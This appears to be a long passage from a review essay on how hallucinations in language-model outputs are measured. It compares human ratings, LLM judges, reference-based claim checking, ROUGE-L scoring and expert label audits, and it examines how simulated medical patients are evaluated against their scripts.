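| Answers to short factual questions | 0.645 | 0.852 | 0.919 |

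On claims about documents, the worst judge that saw the document did far better than the best judge that didn't, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because nobody can tell whether a document supports a claim without seeing it. The short factual questions are a fairer test, since a judge might already know the answers, and evidence raised the score considerably there too. A reference answer helped only when there was a single right answer. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and a judge that sees just one may reject true sentences because that summary leaves them out.

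Without evidence, these judges often made the opposite mistake to Hosking's crowdworkers. They flagged 80% of the correct sentences in the news summaries, compared with 31% when they had the article. On the short questions, a judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues think seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything different, but the wording of the two prompts also differed.

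If some reference-free judges flag too much and others too little, the hallucination rate depends on the choice of judge. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, show how large the effect can be with recent models. Five judges looked for hallucinations, without a reference answer, in the same 200 answers from a small model that coaches dental hygiene students.

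| Judge | Answers flagged as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% |

No dental expert has graded the answers, so nobody can say which rate is closest to the truth. GPT-6.1 Sol might be catching errors that the other judges miss, or it might be flagging correct statements. All five judges gave a second coaching model a lower rate, between 3.5% and 21.5%, so the judges may be more useful for comparing models than for measuring how often one hallucinates. But the difference between the two coaching models did not meet the researchers' criterion for a reliable result, so even the comparison is uncertain.

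### Style and self-preference in LLM judges

LLM judges can respond to style too. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, GPT-4's preferences followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', but GPT-4 favored ChatGPT slightly more. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrites scientific ideas in different styles while keeping their content the same, and finds that style still sways LLM judges. It tests judgments of the quality of ideas, so it does not show how much style changes a hallucination score.

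Such biases likely come partly from human ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies. Replacing crowdworkers with a judge trained on their choices may therefore preserve these biases and make them harder to notice.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to give higher scores to its own answers or to those of related models. It could be a form of style bias, since DeShong and colleagues cite research that links it to how familiar a text is to the judge. Reference answers written by people reduced it in *No Free Labels*. DeShong and colleagues tested their five judges for it, and none met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the coaching models' training data. This is reassuring, but the test covered only two small coaching models and could have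 missed a modest bias.

An evaluator can try to correct for a judge's biases by having people label some of the answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. That condition usually holds when a new model may be better than any available judge.

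### Raters with time and evidence

Defenders of ratings can reply that most of these studies used hurried or untrained people. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and motivated annotators, or carefully combining the verdicts of several annotators. Their results support this. When they carefully rated normal outputs themselves, they found factual errors almost five times as often as the crowdworkers did. The correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions also came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

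Raters seem to need both time and evidence to judge accuracy. Wen and colleagues' readers had the passage and a financial incentive to answer correctly, but the passage was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and few people could read that much in three minutes. Wu and Aji's experts spent about two minutes on each pair of answers and often noticed major errors. But they rated an answer with one minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number, almost as highly as a correct one (1137 versus 1162). Someone who doesn't already know the fact can't detect that kind of error by reading carefully.

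Irrelevant details can sway people's ratings even when the text contains everything they need to judge it. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. They needed no outside knowledge to spot the flawed arguments. Comments with a logical fallacy averaged 2.40 without a label and 3.35 when labeled as written by a human, and participants who saw that label also worked faster. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar ratings regardless of the label. The experiment tested labels rather than tone, so it doesn't replicate Hosking's study, but it suggests that current LLM judges may resist some cues that mislead people.

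Raters who are supposed to correct an LLM judge should reach their own verdict before they see the judge's. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns against showing them the judge's verdict first to save time. It describes an experiment in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. Time pressure makes this over-reliance worse.

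The reply is largely right, but it changes what rating means. Suppose the simulated patient is asked about medicines and calmly answers that she takes none. A rater can't detect the mistake from her tone. A careful rater has to find the line in the script about her blood-pressure tablet, then do the same for her smoking, her father and everything else she mentions. The rater has then checked the claims, and recording only a 4 out of 5 would discard the information about which ones were wrong.

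Claim checking may also reduce the influence of tone directly, because a short claim such as "she takes no regular medicine" keeps little of the original style. This needs testing. Wen and colleagues asked for one verdict on each output and suggest studying whether evaluators who give more detailed feedback would be harder to mislead. A useful experiment would give the same crowdworkers Hosking's outputs both whole and as lists of claims, with the same time for each.

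Extra time and care help raters least with open-ended advice and forecasts, where the case for using ratings is otherwise strongest. With nothing to look up, a rater has few ways to tell a well-founded answer from one that only sounds well-founded.

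## How checking against a reference goes wrong

Checking claims against a reference can still produce wrong verdicts. The checker may treat anything missing from the reference as false. An LLM judge may ignore the reference and rely on what it learned in training. The reference may also contain mistakes.

### Missing from the reference is not the same as false

In tests of factual knowledge, the gold answer to a question is often only a word or two. For a question about which city the River Yarra flows through, the gold answer is "Melbourne". A model replied that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The reply is true, but the gold answer doesn't mention Victoria.

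Valjakka and colleagues, who use this example, write their definitions of faithfulness and factual correctness as formulas. Each equals 1 when an answer a counts as a hallucination against a reference R:

unfaithful(a, R) = 1 if ∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c, otherwise 0

incorrect(a, R) = 1 if ∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c or (verifiable(c) and not true(c)), otherwise 0

Here ∃ means "there is at least one", R ⊭ c means the reference doesn't give enough evidence for claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means the reference contradicts c. A verifiable claim is a specific one, such as a name or a date. The first formula flags any unsupported claim, and the second flags only contradictions and false specific claims.

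| Answer to the Yarra question | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Passes | Passes |
| Sydney | Fails | Fails |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Fails | Fails |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Fails | Passes |
| I am not sure | Passes | Passes |

The criteria disagree only about a right answer with a true addition, but chatbots add details to their answers all the time.

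To see how much this matters, the researchers had three small models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) answer the same 300 questions from three public datasets. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and could search the web when the gold answer was not enough to judge a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271, giving the kappa of 0.81 mentioned earlier.

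Seven LLM judges then labelled the 900 answers. One prompt had the judge assess faithfulness by treating the gold answer as the truth, using no outside knowledge and flagging any unsupported claim. Another had the judge assess factual correctness without flagging correct details just because they were missing from the gold answer. Changing the prompt affected the labels of the two most capable judges very differently. The percentages below are the shares of each model's answers that count as hallucinated.

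| Source of the labels | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Kappa with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% | – |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% | 0.02–0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% | 0.62–0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 44.7% | 48.3% | 54.3% | 0.69–0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual-correctness prompt | 35.7% | 44.3% | 52.3% | 0.71–0.76 |

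With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers. A reader who took that as the rate of false answers would conclude that nearly all of them were false, but the annotator found nothing wrong with about half. The wrong criterion distorted the comparison between models less, since the ranking of the three models is the same in every row. But it shrank the gap between Gemma and Llama from 6.7 points to 1.7, and a slightly different set of questions could easily reverse a gap that small.

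The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped the judges by itself. Valjakka and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5-mini a short and a long prompt for each criterion. For factual correctness, kappa was 0.71 with the short prompt and 0.74 with the long one. For faithfulness, it was 0.41 and 0.31. So most of the difference came from the criterion, which can be stated in one sentence.

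A second experiment confirmed that true additions were a large part of the problem. The researchers took 138 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model delete everything but the core answer, which cut the average length from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, had flagged 52.9% of the full answers. It still flagged 23.2% of the shortened ones, so additions can't be the only cause.

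### What the more lenient rule misses

With the factual-correctness prompt instead of the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged fewer of the answers that the annotator had passed, but it missed more hallucinated answers. The number flagged fell from 381 to 76 out of 499, and the number missed rose from 4 to 47 out of 401.

This is expected, because a judge applying the more lenient rule has to know whether an added detail is true, and a one-word gold answer doesn't include that information. The annotators could look the detail up, but the judge's prompt supplied only the gold answer. The judge therefore had no reference for anything beyond the core answer.

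Weaker judge models often miss hallucinations. Llama-3-8B, used as a judge, missed 43 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers with the faithfulness prompt and 117 with the factual-correctness prompt. It had applied the rule correctly in six simple test cases beforehand, so its errors seem to come from a lack of knowledge rather than a misunderstanding of the rule.

Longer answers are harder for every judge. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. One remedy is to search for evidence on each added claim, as SAFE does. An evaluator who can't do that can at least report contradicted and unsupported claims separately.

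### Scoring by shared words

Many studies of hallucination detectors label their test answers with ROUGE-L instead of a judge. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order, and the studies count an answer as hallucinated if it scores below a threshold. Most of the studies that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed set the threshold at 0.3 or 0.5.

If L is the length of the longest sequence of words that the two texts share, then:

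precision P = L / words in the answer

recall R = L / words in the gold answer

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

The model's full reply to the Yarra question has 19 words, one of which is "Melbourne", so its precision is 1/19, its recall is 1, and its ROUGE-L score is 0.10. This true answer would count as a hallucination under either threshold. The false answer "Sydney, not Melbourne" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.50 and would pass a threshold of 0.3.

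A high threshold makes more sense when models answer in a few words. For the sentence-length answers in this study, the best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, and even then kappa with the annotator was only 0.35 to 0.47. At such low thresholds, most of the errors were missed hallucinations. A program trained to decide whether one text follows from another flagged too many answers instead, at least 95% of every model's, because almost nothing in a full sentence follows from a single word.

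Labels like these can also distort research on hallucination detection, because a detector is scored on whether it predicts the label, even when the label is wrong. Valjakka and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025) as warning that automatic scores can overstate progress or rank methods in the wrong order.

### When strict faithfulness is the right test

For some tasks, adding a true statement is a fault. A company's chatbot that answers customers from its refund policy might add a correct statement about consumer law in the customer's country. The company has not approved that statement, and the customer can't find it in the policy. Summaries have the same problem, because readers will assume that everything in a summary comes from the original document. The simulated patient is an even clearer case, because she exists only in her script.

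GPT-5.4 roughly followed the faithfulness prompt, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer answers and probably accepted many additions that the prompt required it to flag. So although Claude Opus 4.7 agreed better with people in this study, it might be the worse choice for tasks like checking summaries. The study can't confirm this, because its human labels cover only factual correctness.

Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating the criterion, wording the judge's prompt to match, and testing the judge against a small set of human labels before relying on it. The human labels have to use the same criterion.

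### Judges that override the reference

Claude Opus 4.7 may simply have read its instructions generously, but other judges have rejected the gold answer itself. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested for this in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) by replacing gold answers with wrong ones. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. For a question about what makes up Iceland, for example, "glaciers" replaced "volcanoes".

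The judge only had to say whether a model's answer matched the gold answer in the prompt. If the gold answer was "glaciers", it should have accepted a sentence saying that Iceland is made up of glaciers and rejected one about volcanoes. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Original gold answer | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|
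| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected most answers, not because it was guessing. After a random swap, it accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the gold answer and correctly rejected 85.5% of those that did not. It rejected false answers for being false and true ones for not matching the gold answer. Llama-3.3-70B accepted more of the true answers, 58%, even though they conflicted with the gold answer it had been given. A single wrong gold answer can therefore lower a model's score with one judge and leave it unchanged with another.

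Lee and colleagues trace the fault to the judges' own knowledge. When they chose a gold answer that was wrong but matched the judge's memory, the judge's accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could do the comparison when there was no conflict. The drop in accuracy was larger when the wrong answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. The smaller drop for fast-changing facts is reassuring, because a common legitimate reason for a gold answer to conflict with a judge's memory is that the world has changed since the judge's training.

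Random swaps are also an extreme test. One set the gold answer to 126 for the number of University of California campuses (there are ten), and no real benchmark would contain many errors that absurd. The plausible swaps are closer to the mistakes a careless annotator might make. They lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 22.0 points on SciQ but by only 8.4 to 13.0 points on the other three datasets.

### Whether a more capable judge helps

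Lee and colleagues conclude that the fault persists as the capacity of judges increases, and they call it a fundamental limitation. By capacity they mean the number of parameters within a model family, and their results support the conclusion in that narrow sense. Without reasoning, for example, Qwen-3-30B did worse than Qwen-3-4B after random swaps on SciQ.

But the study's own results show that some judges largely avoid the fault. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which works through a problem before answering, reached 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version. Reasoning helped the 4B model much less (58.3%, compared with 54.7%), so size mattered among the reasoning models. "Fundamental limitation" is too strong a term for a fault that almost disappeared in GPT-5, the newest judge tested, although the study included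 no other model of its kind.

Asking an older model to reason can make it worse at following the reference. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, the drop in its performance after SciQ's gold answers were randomly swapped grew from 48.7 points to 66.2. They read 50 cases in which this prompt had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had used its own knowledge to overrule the gold answer. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped gold answer was Bing Russell. The judge said the answer should be Shere Khan and failed the response that matched the gold answer. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the gold answer reduced the drop to 34.1 points, which is still far too large.

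The study matters most for evaluators who use small or older judges to save money, and for anyone reading benchmark results from 2024 and 2025, when GPT-4o was a common judge. Evaluators can easily test a new judge the same way, by swapping a few dozen gold answers and counting how often the judge follows the swapped ones.

A judge that always follows the gold answer will fail true answers whenever the gold answer is wrong. It would be more useful for a judge to grade against the reference as instructed and report separately that the reference looks mistaken, though someone would then have to decide whether the judge or the reference is right.

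### How well experts label difficult claims

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hiring experts avoids wrong gold labels. The experts checked deep research reports, which are long reports that AI agents compile by searching the web and reading papers. They were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each had published in the relevant field, posed the research questions, and picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking. Their full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

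The researchers tested the experts by mixing 143 claims with known answers in with the others. They had planted an error in 120 of these, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. The experts judged 87 of the 143 correctly, or 60.8%.

A checker who marked every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored at least 84%, because so many of them contained planted errors. The experts made 56 mistakes, and only 23 of the hidden claims had no planted error, so they must have accepted at least 33 claims that did. The result shows that specialists overlook many mistakes in fluent text about their own subject. But only 27% of claims in the rest of the test set were unsupported, and experts who tend to believe what they read would make fewer mistakes there, so the result does not show that 39% of the labels in an expert-made benchmark are wrong.

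### Auditing the labels before scoring

Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called audit-then-score, in which the gold labels remain open to challenge:

1. Experts label the claims, which gives the first version of the benchmark.
2. A verification agent, a language model that searches for and reads the relevant literature, checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its verdict and its evidence.
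3. An auditor, who may be a human expert or another agent, compares that evidence with the reasons for the existing label, and changes the label only if the agent has the stronger case.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

The PhD students served as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger agent. They were not told how good the agents were. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% (130 of 143 claims) after the third.

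The procedure for challenging a label depends on claim checkers recording their reasons and the benchmark publishing them, because a challenger can't dispute reasoning they can't see.

### How much of the gain belongs to the agents

For the first audit, the published percentages can be turned back into counts of hidden claims.

| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Right after the audit | Wrong after the audit |
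|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The experts alone were right about 87 claims, the agent alone about 104, and the experts after the audit about 115. Replacing the experts with the agent would have produced 17 of the 28 extra correct verdicts. The other 11 came from the experts choosing when to follow the agent. They kept their own correct verdict in 19 of the 23 cases where the agent was wrong, so they were not just deferring to it. It probably helped that they had reached their own verdicts first, as the University of New Hampshire's guide advises.

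Some of the improvement might have come from looking at the same claims again, since the study had no comparison group that rechecked its labels without an agent. But the experts corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had got wrong, which suggests that a second look alone achieved little. The agent's agreement may also have discouraged them from reconsidering. In either case, audits of this kind don't correct the errors that experts and agents share.

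Experts may not be needed for every audit. When Huang and colleagues had the agents audit one another, the result was always more accurate than the audited agent alone. The researchers plan to use agents for most future revisions but bring experts back once more than 5% of the labels have changed, partly because repeated revisions could fit the benchmark to the tendencies of the agents that proposed them.

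That risk already affects the published scores. The team's own agent, DeepFact-Eval, proposed the revisions in the second and third rounds. Measured against the resulting labels, it judged 83.4% of claims correctly when running on GPT-4.1 and 87.2% on GPT-5, while SAFE scored 55.9% and VeriScore 52.5%. Helping to write the labels will tend to raise DeepFact-Eval's score, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of almost 30 points. SAFE confirmed only 40.6% of the claims that the benchmark counts as supported. It reads search snippets, while the evidence for a scientific claim is often spread across a whole paper. When the snippets contain nothing useful, SAFE marks the claim as unsupported, so it again treats a claim as false because it found no evidence for it.

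### Errors in existing datasets

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on older datasets and examined the cases where it disagreed with the gold label. It disagreed on 29 of 188 claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts. For 12 of those 29, the dataset's own evidence did not justify the gold label.

One of these claims is that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer, which SciFact labels as supported. The abstract reports no convincing association for common variants of the gene. It also mentions a rare variant whose carriers had about 2.3 times the odds of breast cancer, although that estimate was uncertain. The label is fair for common variants, but the claim covers the whole gene.

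Other labels were reasonable when annotators wrote them but have since become doubtful. SciFact gives the label "supported" to a claim that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Later research with longer follow-up has found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

After experts reviewed the cases where the agent disagreed with SciFact's labels, Huang and colleagues raised their estimate of the agent's accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. Part of that increase is extrapolated, because the experts couldn't settle some of the disputed cases. Reviewing only the disagreements can also raise the agent's score but never lower it, because when the agent matches a wrong label, its answer still counts as correct. A fairer review would include a random sample of the cases where the agent and the label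 agreed.

Even an imperfect review is better than leaving known errors in place, which is why some developers have published corrected editions of short-answer tests. But once labels can change, a score means little without the benchmark version. Huang and colleagues tie each result to a specific version and keep a log of the changes. Without such a log, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from revised answers.

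## Simulated patients, judged by rating and by script

Medical students often practise taking patient histories with actors, which is expensive and hard to repeat. A language model can play the patient, working from a written case like the constructed one about the woman with chest pain. These systems are especially well suited to claim checking because the patient is usually fictional, so no other source can contradict the case.

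Most researchers have still relied on ratings. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients*, reviewed 28 studies, 23 of which evaluated virtual patients in use. The evaluations "largely focused on subjective indicators", meaning users' experiences. Users judged the virtual patients in 18 studies and experts did in four. Only three studies used a validated questionnaire, and only five measured what the users had learned. The conclusions about virtual patients were positive in all 23.

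Students can judge whether a simulated patient is convincing or easy to talk to, but not whether a symptom comes from the case, because the exercise only works if they haven't read it. The review may understate how often researchers check this, because it sorts evaluations by technology, realism and usefulness for learning, with no heading for agreement with the case. At least one of the 23 studies did compare the patient's answers with the script.

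### A patient rated 4.38 out of 5

*LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback* (Voigt, Sugamiya and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated patient that students can examine as well as question. Gemini 1.5 Flash receives a role description with the patient's history, symptoms and behaviour, and controls an animated figure that speaks and moves. If a student lifts the figure's arm, the model receives the new position and can make the patient respond, for example by complaining of pain.

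Eight experienced physicians, four medical assistants and six medical students each spent about ten minutes on a neurological examination of the patient's arms. They rated the patient from 1 (poor) to 5 (very good).

| Rating | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 4.78 | 0.42 |
| Movement | 4.25 | 1.02 |
| Reactions | 4.11 | 0.81 |
| Overall | 4.38 | 0.74 |
| Overall, physicians only | 4.56 | 0.61 |
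| Overall, students only | 4.43 | 0.47 |
| Overall, assistants only | 4.01 | 0.99 |

The overall score is the average of the first three rows, so the conversation, where the model is most likely to invent a history, counts for only a third. Participants commented on the patient's realism and on how well it followed commands. One wanted it to understand two commands in one sentence.

Voigt and colleagues don't report comparing the patient's answers with the role description, so a patient that invented symptoms could have received the same 4.38. Their example of this kind of examination features John Miller, a 46-year-old with neck pain. Suppose his role description mentions only the neck, but he tells the student that two of his fingers have gone numb. A physician would find this believable, since a trapped nerve in the neck can cause both symptoms, and might rate the conversation higher for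 the extra detail. The student would then pursue a diagnosis that the case doesn't support. The system already had the information needed to check the patient's answers, because a virtual tutor receives the role description and the full transcript to grade the student.

### Comparing each answer with the script

An earlier study made this comparison for every answer. Holderried, Stegemann–Philipps and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient*, had GPT-3.5 play Ferdinand Wunderlich, a 48-year-old office worker with nausea and chronic fatigue who has lost 10 kg in six weeks. In written conversations with 28 students, the chatbot produced 826 pairs of questions and answers. One researcher classified each pair and discussed unclear cases with a second:

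1. Does the script cover the question explicitly, partly or not at all?
2. Does the answer use information stated in the script, information the script implies, or invented information?
3. How plausible is the answer medically, from +2 (plausible and highly specific to the case) to −2 (very implausible)?

The first two steps are a form of claim checking. The third is a rating, but a narrow one made by someone who knows the script.

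| Script's coverage of the question | Answers | Stated in the script | Implied by the script | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 499 | 94.4% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Partial | 112 | 48.2% | 42.0% | 9.8% |
| None | 195 | 18.5% | 25.1% | 56.4% |

GPT-3.5 rarely invented anything when the script contained the answer. It mostly invented details when students asked about things the script left out, such as recent holidays. The overall rate of invention therefore depends on the script and the students' questions as well as the model, and a longer script would probably have lowered it.

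For the third step, the researchers split answers that covered several topics, which gave 860 answers in all. Of the 140 that used invented information, 11 were implausible, compared with 3 of the 714 that relied on the script. In one of the two worst answers, Wunderlich said he drank 10 to 12 litres a week. The script has him drinking 4 to 5 litres a day, or about 30 a week, and this thirst is an important sign of high blood sugar. Half of the 14 answers rated "rather implausible" were socially desirable. For instance, Wunderlich is overweight and inactive in the script, but he claimed to eat a balanced diet and to have exercised regularly until recently.

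The students gave the chatbot 77 out of 100 for usability, and 26 of the 28 agreed that its responses were useful, appropriate and informative. These ratings may be a fair judgment of the exercise, but they don't show what to correct in the script. The check did show this. Holderried and colleagues reviewed 301 pairs in which the script did not fully cover the question. In 86 of them the script needed more detail under an existing heading, and in 60 it needed a new heading, such as diet, exercise or foreign travel. They extended the script accordingly. The main weakness of the check is that it relies largely on one person's classifications, with no measure of agreement.

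### Harmless invention

In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draft five cases, which they call screenplays, about care before and after surgery. They edited the drafts by hand and had GPT-4o play the patients. They encouraged GPT-4o to invent details of the history that did not affect the main medical issue, because a patient who answers a question about diet with "No information is available" is unrealistic.

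Four trainee anaesthetists asked 547 questions. Two reviewers then independently classified every answer:

1. Did the model answer? If it declined, was the information really missing from the screenplay?
2. If it answered, was the answer in the screenplay?
3. If not, was the question about the history, the examination or the test results?
4. Was the invented content medically reasonable? If not, it counted as a problematic hallucination.

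The model wrongly declined four questions, including one about the patient's ketone levels. Another 79 answers (14.4%) contained details that were not in the screenplay. In one, a patient said he had smoked for about 20 years, and in another, a patient with a fracture rated the pain 8 out of 10. The reviewers judged all 79 reasonable, so the published hallucination rate is 0% rather than the 14.4% that a strict check against the screenplay would have given.

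A true-or-false check can't classify answers like these, because the 20 years of smoking, like the invented sister in the constructed example, are neither true nor false. An evaluator with only two verdicts has to pass both the smoking and John Miller's numb fingers, or fail both. A third verdict, harmless invention, separates details that make the patient more lifelike from details that change the case. This verdict is appropriate only when someone wants a fictional character. Trewren and colleagues point out that if a model were writing notes on a real patient, plausible additions could directly harm the patient.

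But a medically reasonable invention can be harmful. In the case about controlling blood sugar around surgery, GPT-4o made up the patient's insulin doses: 30 units of a long-acting insulin at night and 8 units of a rapid-acting one with meals. The doses are believable, but a trainee has to plan around them, and the next trainee might hear different ones. Another patient denied having any dental crowns, although the examination part of the screenplay describes one. The reviewers accepted this because patients forget dental work and because the model did not have that part of the screenplay when it answered. That makes the error understandable, but the answer still contradicts the case, and the procedure groups it with the years of smoking. The category would be safer to use if reviewers also judged whether the detail could change the diagnosis or treatment.

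Finding no harmful inventions among 79 also does not rule out a low rate of them. When an event does not occur in n independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is roughly 3 / n, which is 3.8% here. The reviewers had also edited the screenplays, which would have helped them notice additions but made them less independent as judges.

### Experts who saw the mismatch

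A script can also set how severe a patient's symptoms should be. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, Bossio-Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 play four patients with depression. Each patient had a target score for each of ten symptoms on a standard scale with a total of 0 to 60. Five experienced clinicians interviewed all four patients and scored them without seeing the targets.

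The clinicians agreed closely with one another (the intraclass correlation was 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But their totals differed from the targets by an average of 5.8 points and tended to be too high. An overestimate of that size would move the mildest patient, whose target was 15, from mild to moderate depression under a common threshold of 20.

The clinicians then saw the targets beside their own scores and rated whether each patient had behaved consistently with its profile. For all 20 interviews, they at least somewhat agreed that it had. These ratings may be reasonable, because the researchers wanted to know whether the patients were still clinically plausible despite the differences. But anyone who read only the ratings would not learn that the scores were systematically too high. Comparing the scores with the targets shows this error, but not whether the model exaggerated the symptoms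 or the clinicians scored them too severely.

### Both methods on the same patients

The most direct comparison is in *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which simulates psychiatric patients from anonymized health records. The paper tests four versions of the patient. The basic version had the record in its prompt. One version added instructions on how the patient speaks and behaves, another added a memory from which the model retrieved events when a question called for them, and the full version had both.

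Each version answered 12 questions on each of 20 cases, or 240 questions in total. Some questions were open, some asked for a specific fact, and some contained a false premise, such as asking when the voices began if the record mentions no voices. A panel of LLM judges compared the answers with the record three times, and the researchers averaged the results. They report three measures:

- Coverage is the share of the expected facts that the patient disclosed.
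- Precision is the share of the clinical facts in the answers that the record supports.
- The hallucination rate measures how often the patient introduced unsupported symptoms, history, experiences or causal explanations.

Three clinicians read the same questions and answers without knowing which version had produced them. They rated the patients from 1 to 5 for realism, fidelity to the case and distinctiveness from other patients.

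| Version | Coverage | Precision | Hallucination rate | Realism | Fidelity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.40% | 86.10% | 7.80% | 2.12 | 2.23 | 1.92 |
| With behaviour instructions | 72.40% | 85.72% | 9.04% | 4.12 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| With memory | 84.83% | 91.64% | 4.52% | 3.55 | 3.87 | 2.77 |
| Full | 88.91% | 93.27% | 3.08% | 4.17 | 4.05 | 3.87 |

The full version comes first under both methods, but the other versions rank differently. The version with behaviour instructions hallucinated most, at twice the rate of the version with memory, yet the clinicians rated it as more realistic (4.12, compared with 3.55 for the version with memory).

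Fidelity is a fairer rating to compare with the hallucination rate, since it is meant to capture consistency with the record. The two measures put five of the six pairs of versions in the same order, compared with four for realism. But fidelity was nearly the same for the version with memory (3.87) and the one with behaviour instructions (3.82), even though the version with memory hallucinated half as often. Adding behaviour instructions to the basic version also raised fidelity by 1.59 points, while coverage stayed the same and the hallucination rate rose slightly.

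The clinicians may have been responding to the patient's manner, much as Hosking's crowdworkers responded to an assertive tone. But the basic patient tended to recite its record like a summary, which is arguably unfaithful to the mental state of the severely depressed person in that record. If so, the fidelity rating is a reasonable measure of the whole performance, though it can't be used as a hallucination rate.

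If the hallucination rate is per answer, the basic version and the version with behaviour instructions differ by only about three answers out of 240. The version with memory and the version with behaviour instructions differ by about 11, which is firmer evidence that the two methods disagree.

The script check also produced two different figures for the full version. Its precision of 93.27% means the record did not support 6.73% of its clinical facts, more than twice its hallucination rate of 3.08%. The two figures probably count different things. Neither allows for harmless invention, so both would count a made-up detail of the kind that Trewren and colleagues encouraged as an error.

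### Why rates from 0.31% to 5% are hard to compare

Li and Lutfi (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, reviewed 39 studies and report hallucination rates from 0.31% to 5%. They recommend 5% as the maximum for future systems. They did not pool the results statistically, partly because the studies used such different metrics.

The figures behind the range come from different kinds of system. The 0.31% is for Qwen2.5-72B after further training on medical dialogues, in conversations of up to five rounds, though Li and Lutfi attribute it to GPT-4o in another passage. Before that training, the model's rate was 3.71%. With prompts that assign the model a role, the rate was 4.97%. The figure "below 5%" comes from research on AMIE, which Li and Lutfi describe elsewhere as a diagnostic system that researchers compared with physicians,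 so it was playing the doctor rather than the patient.

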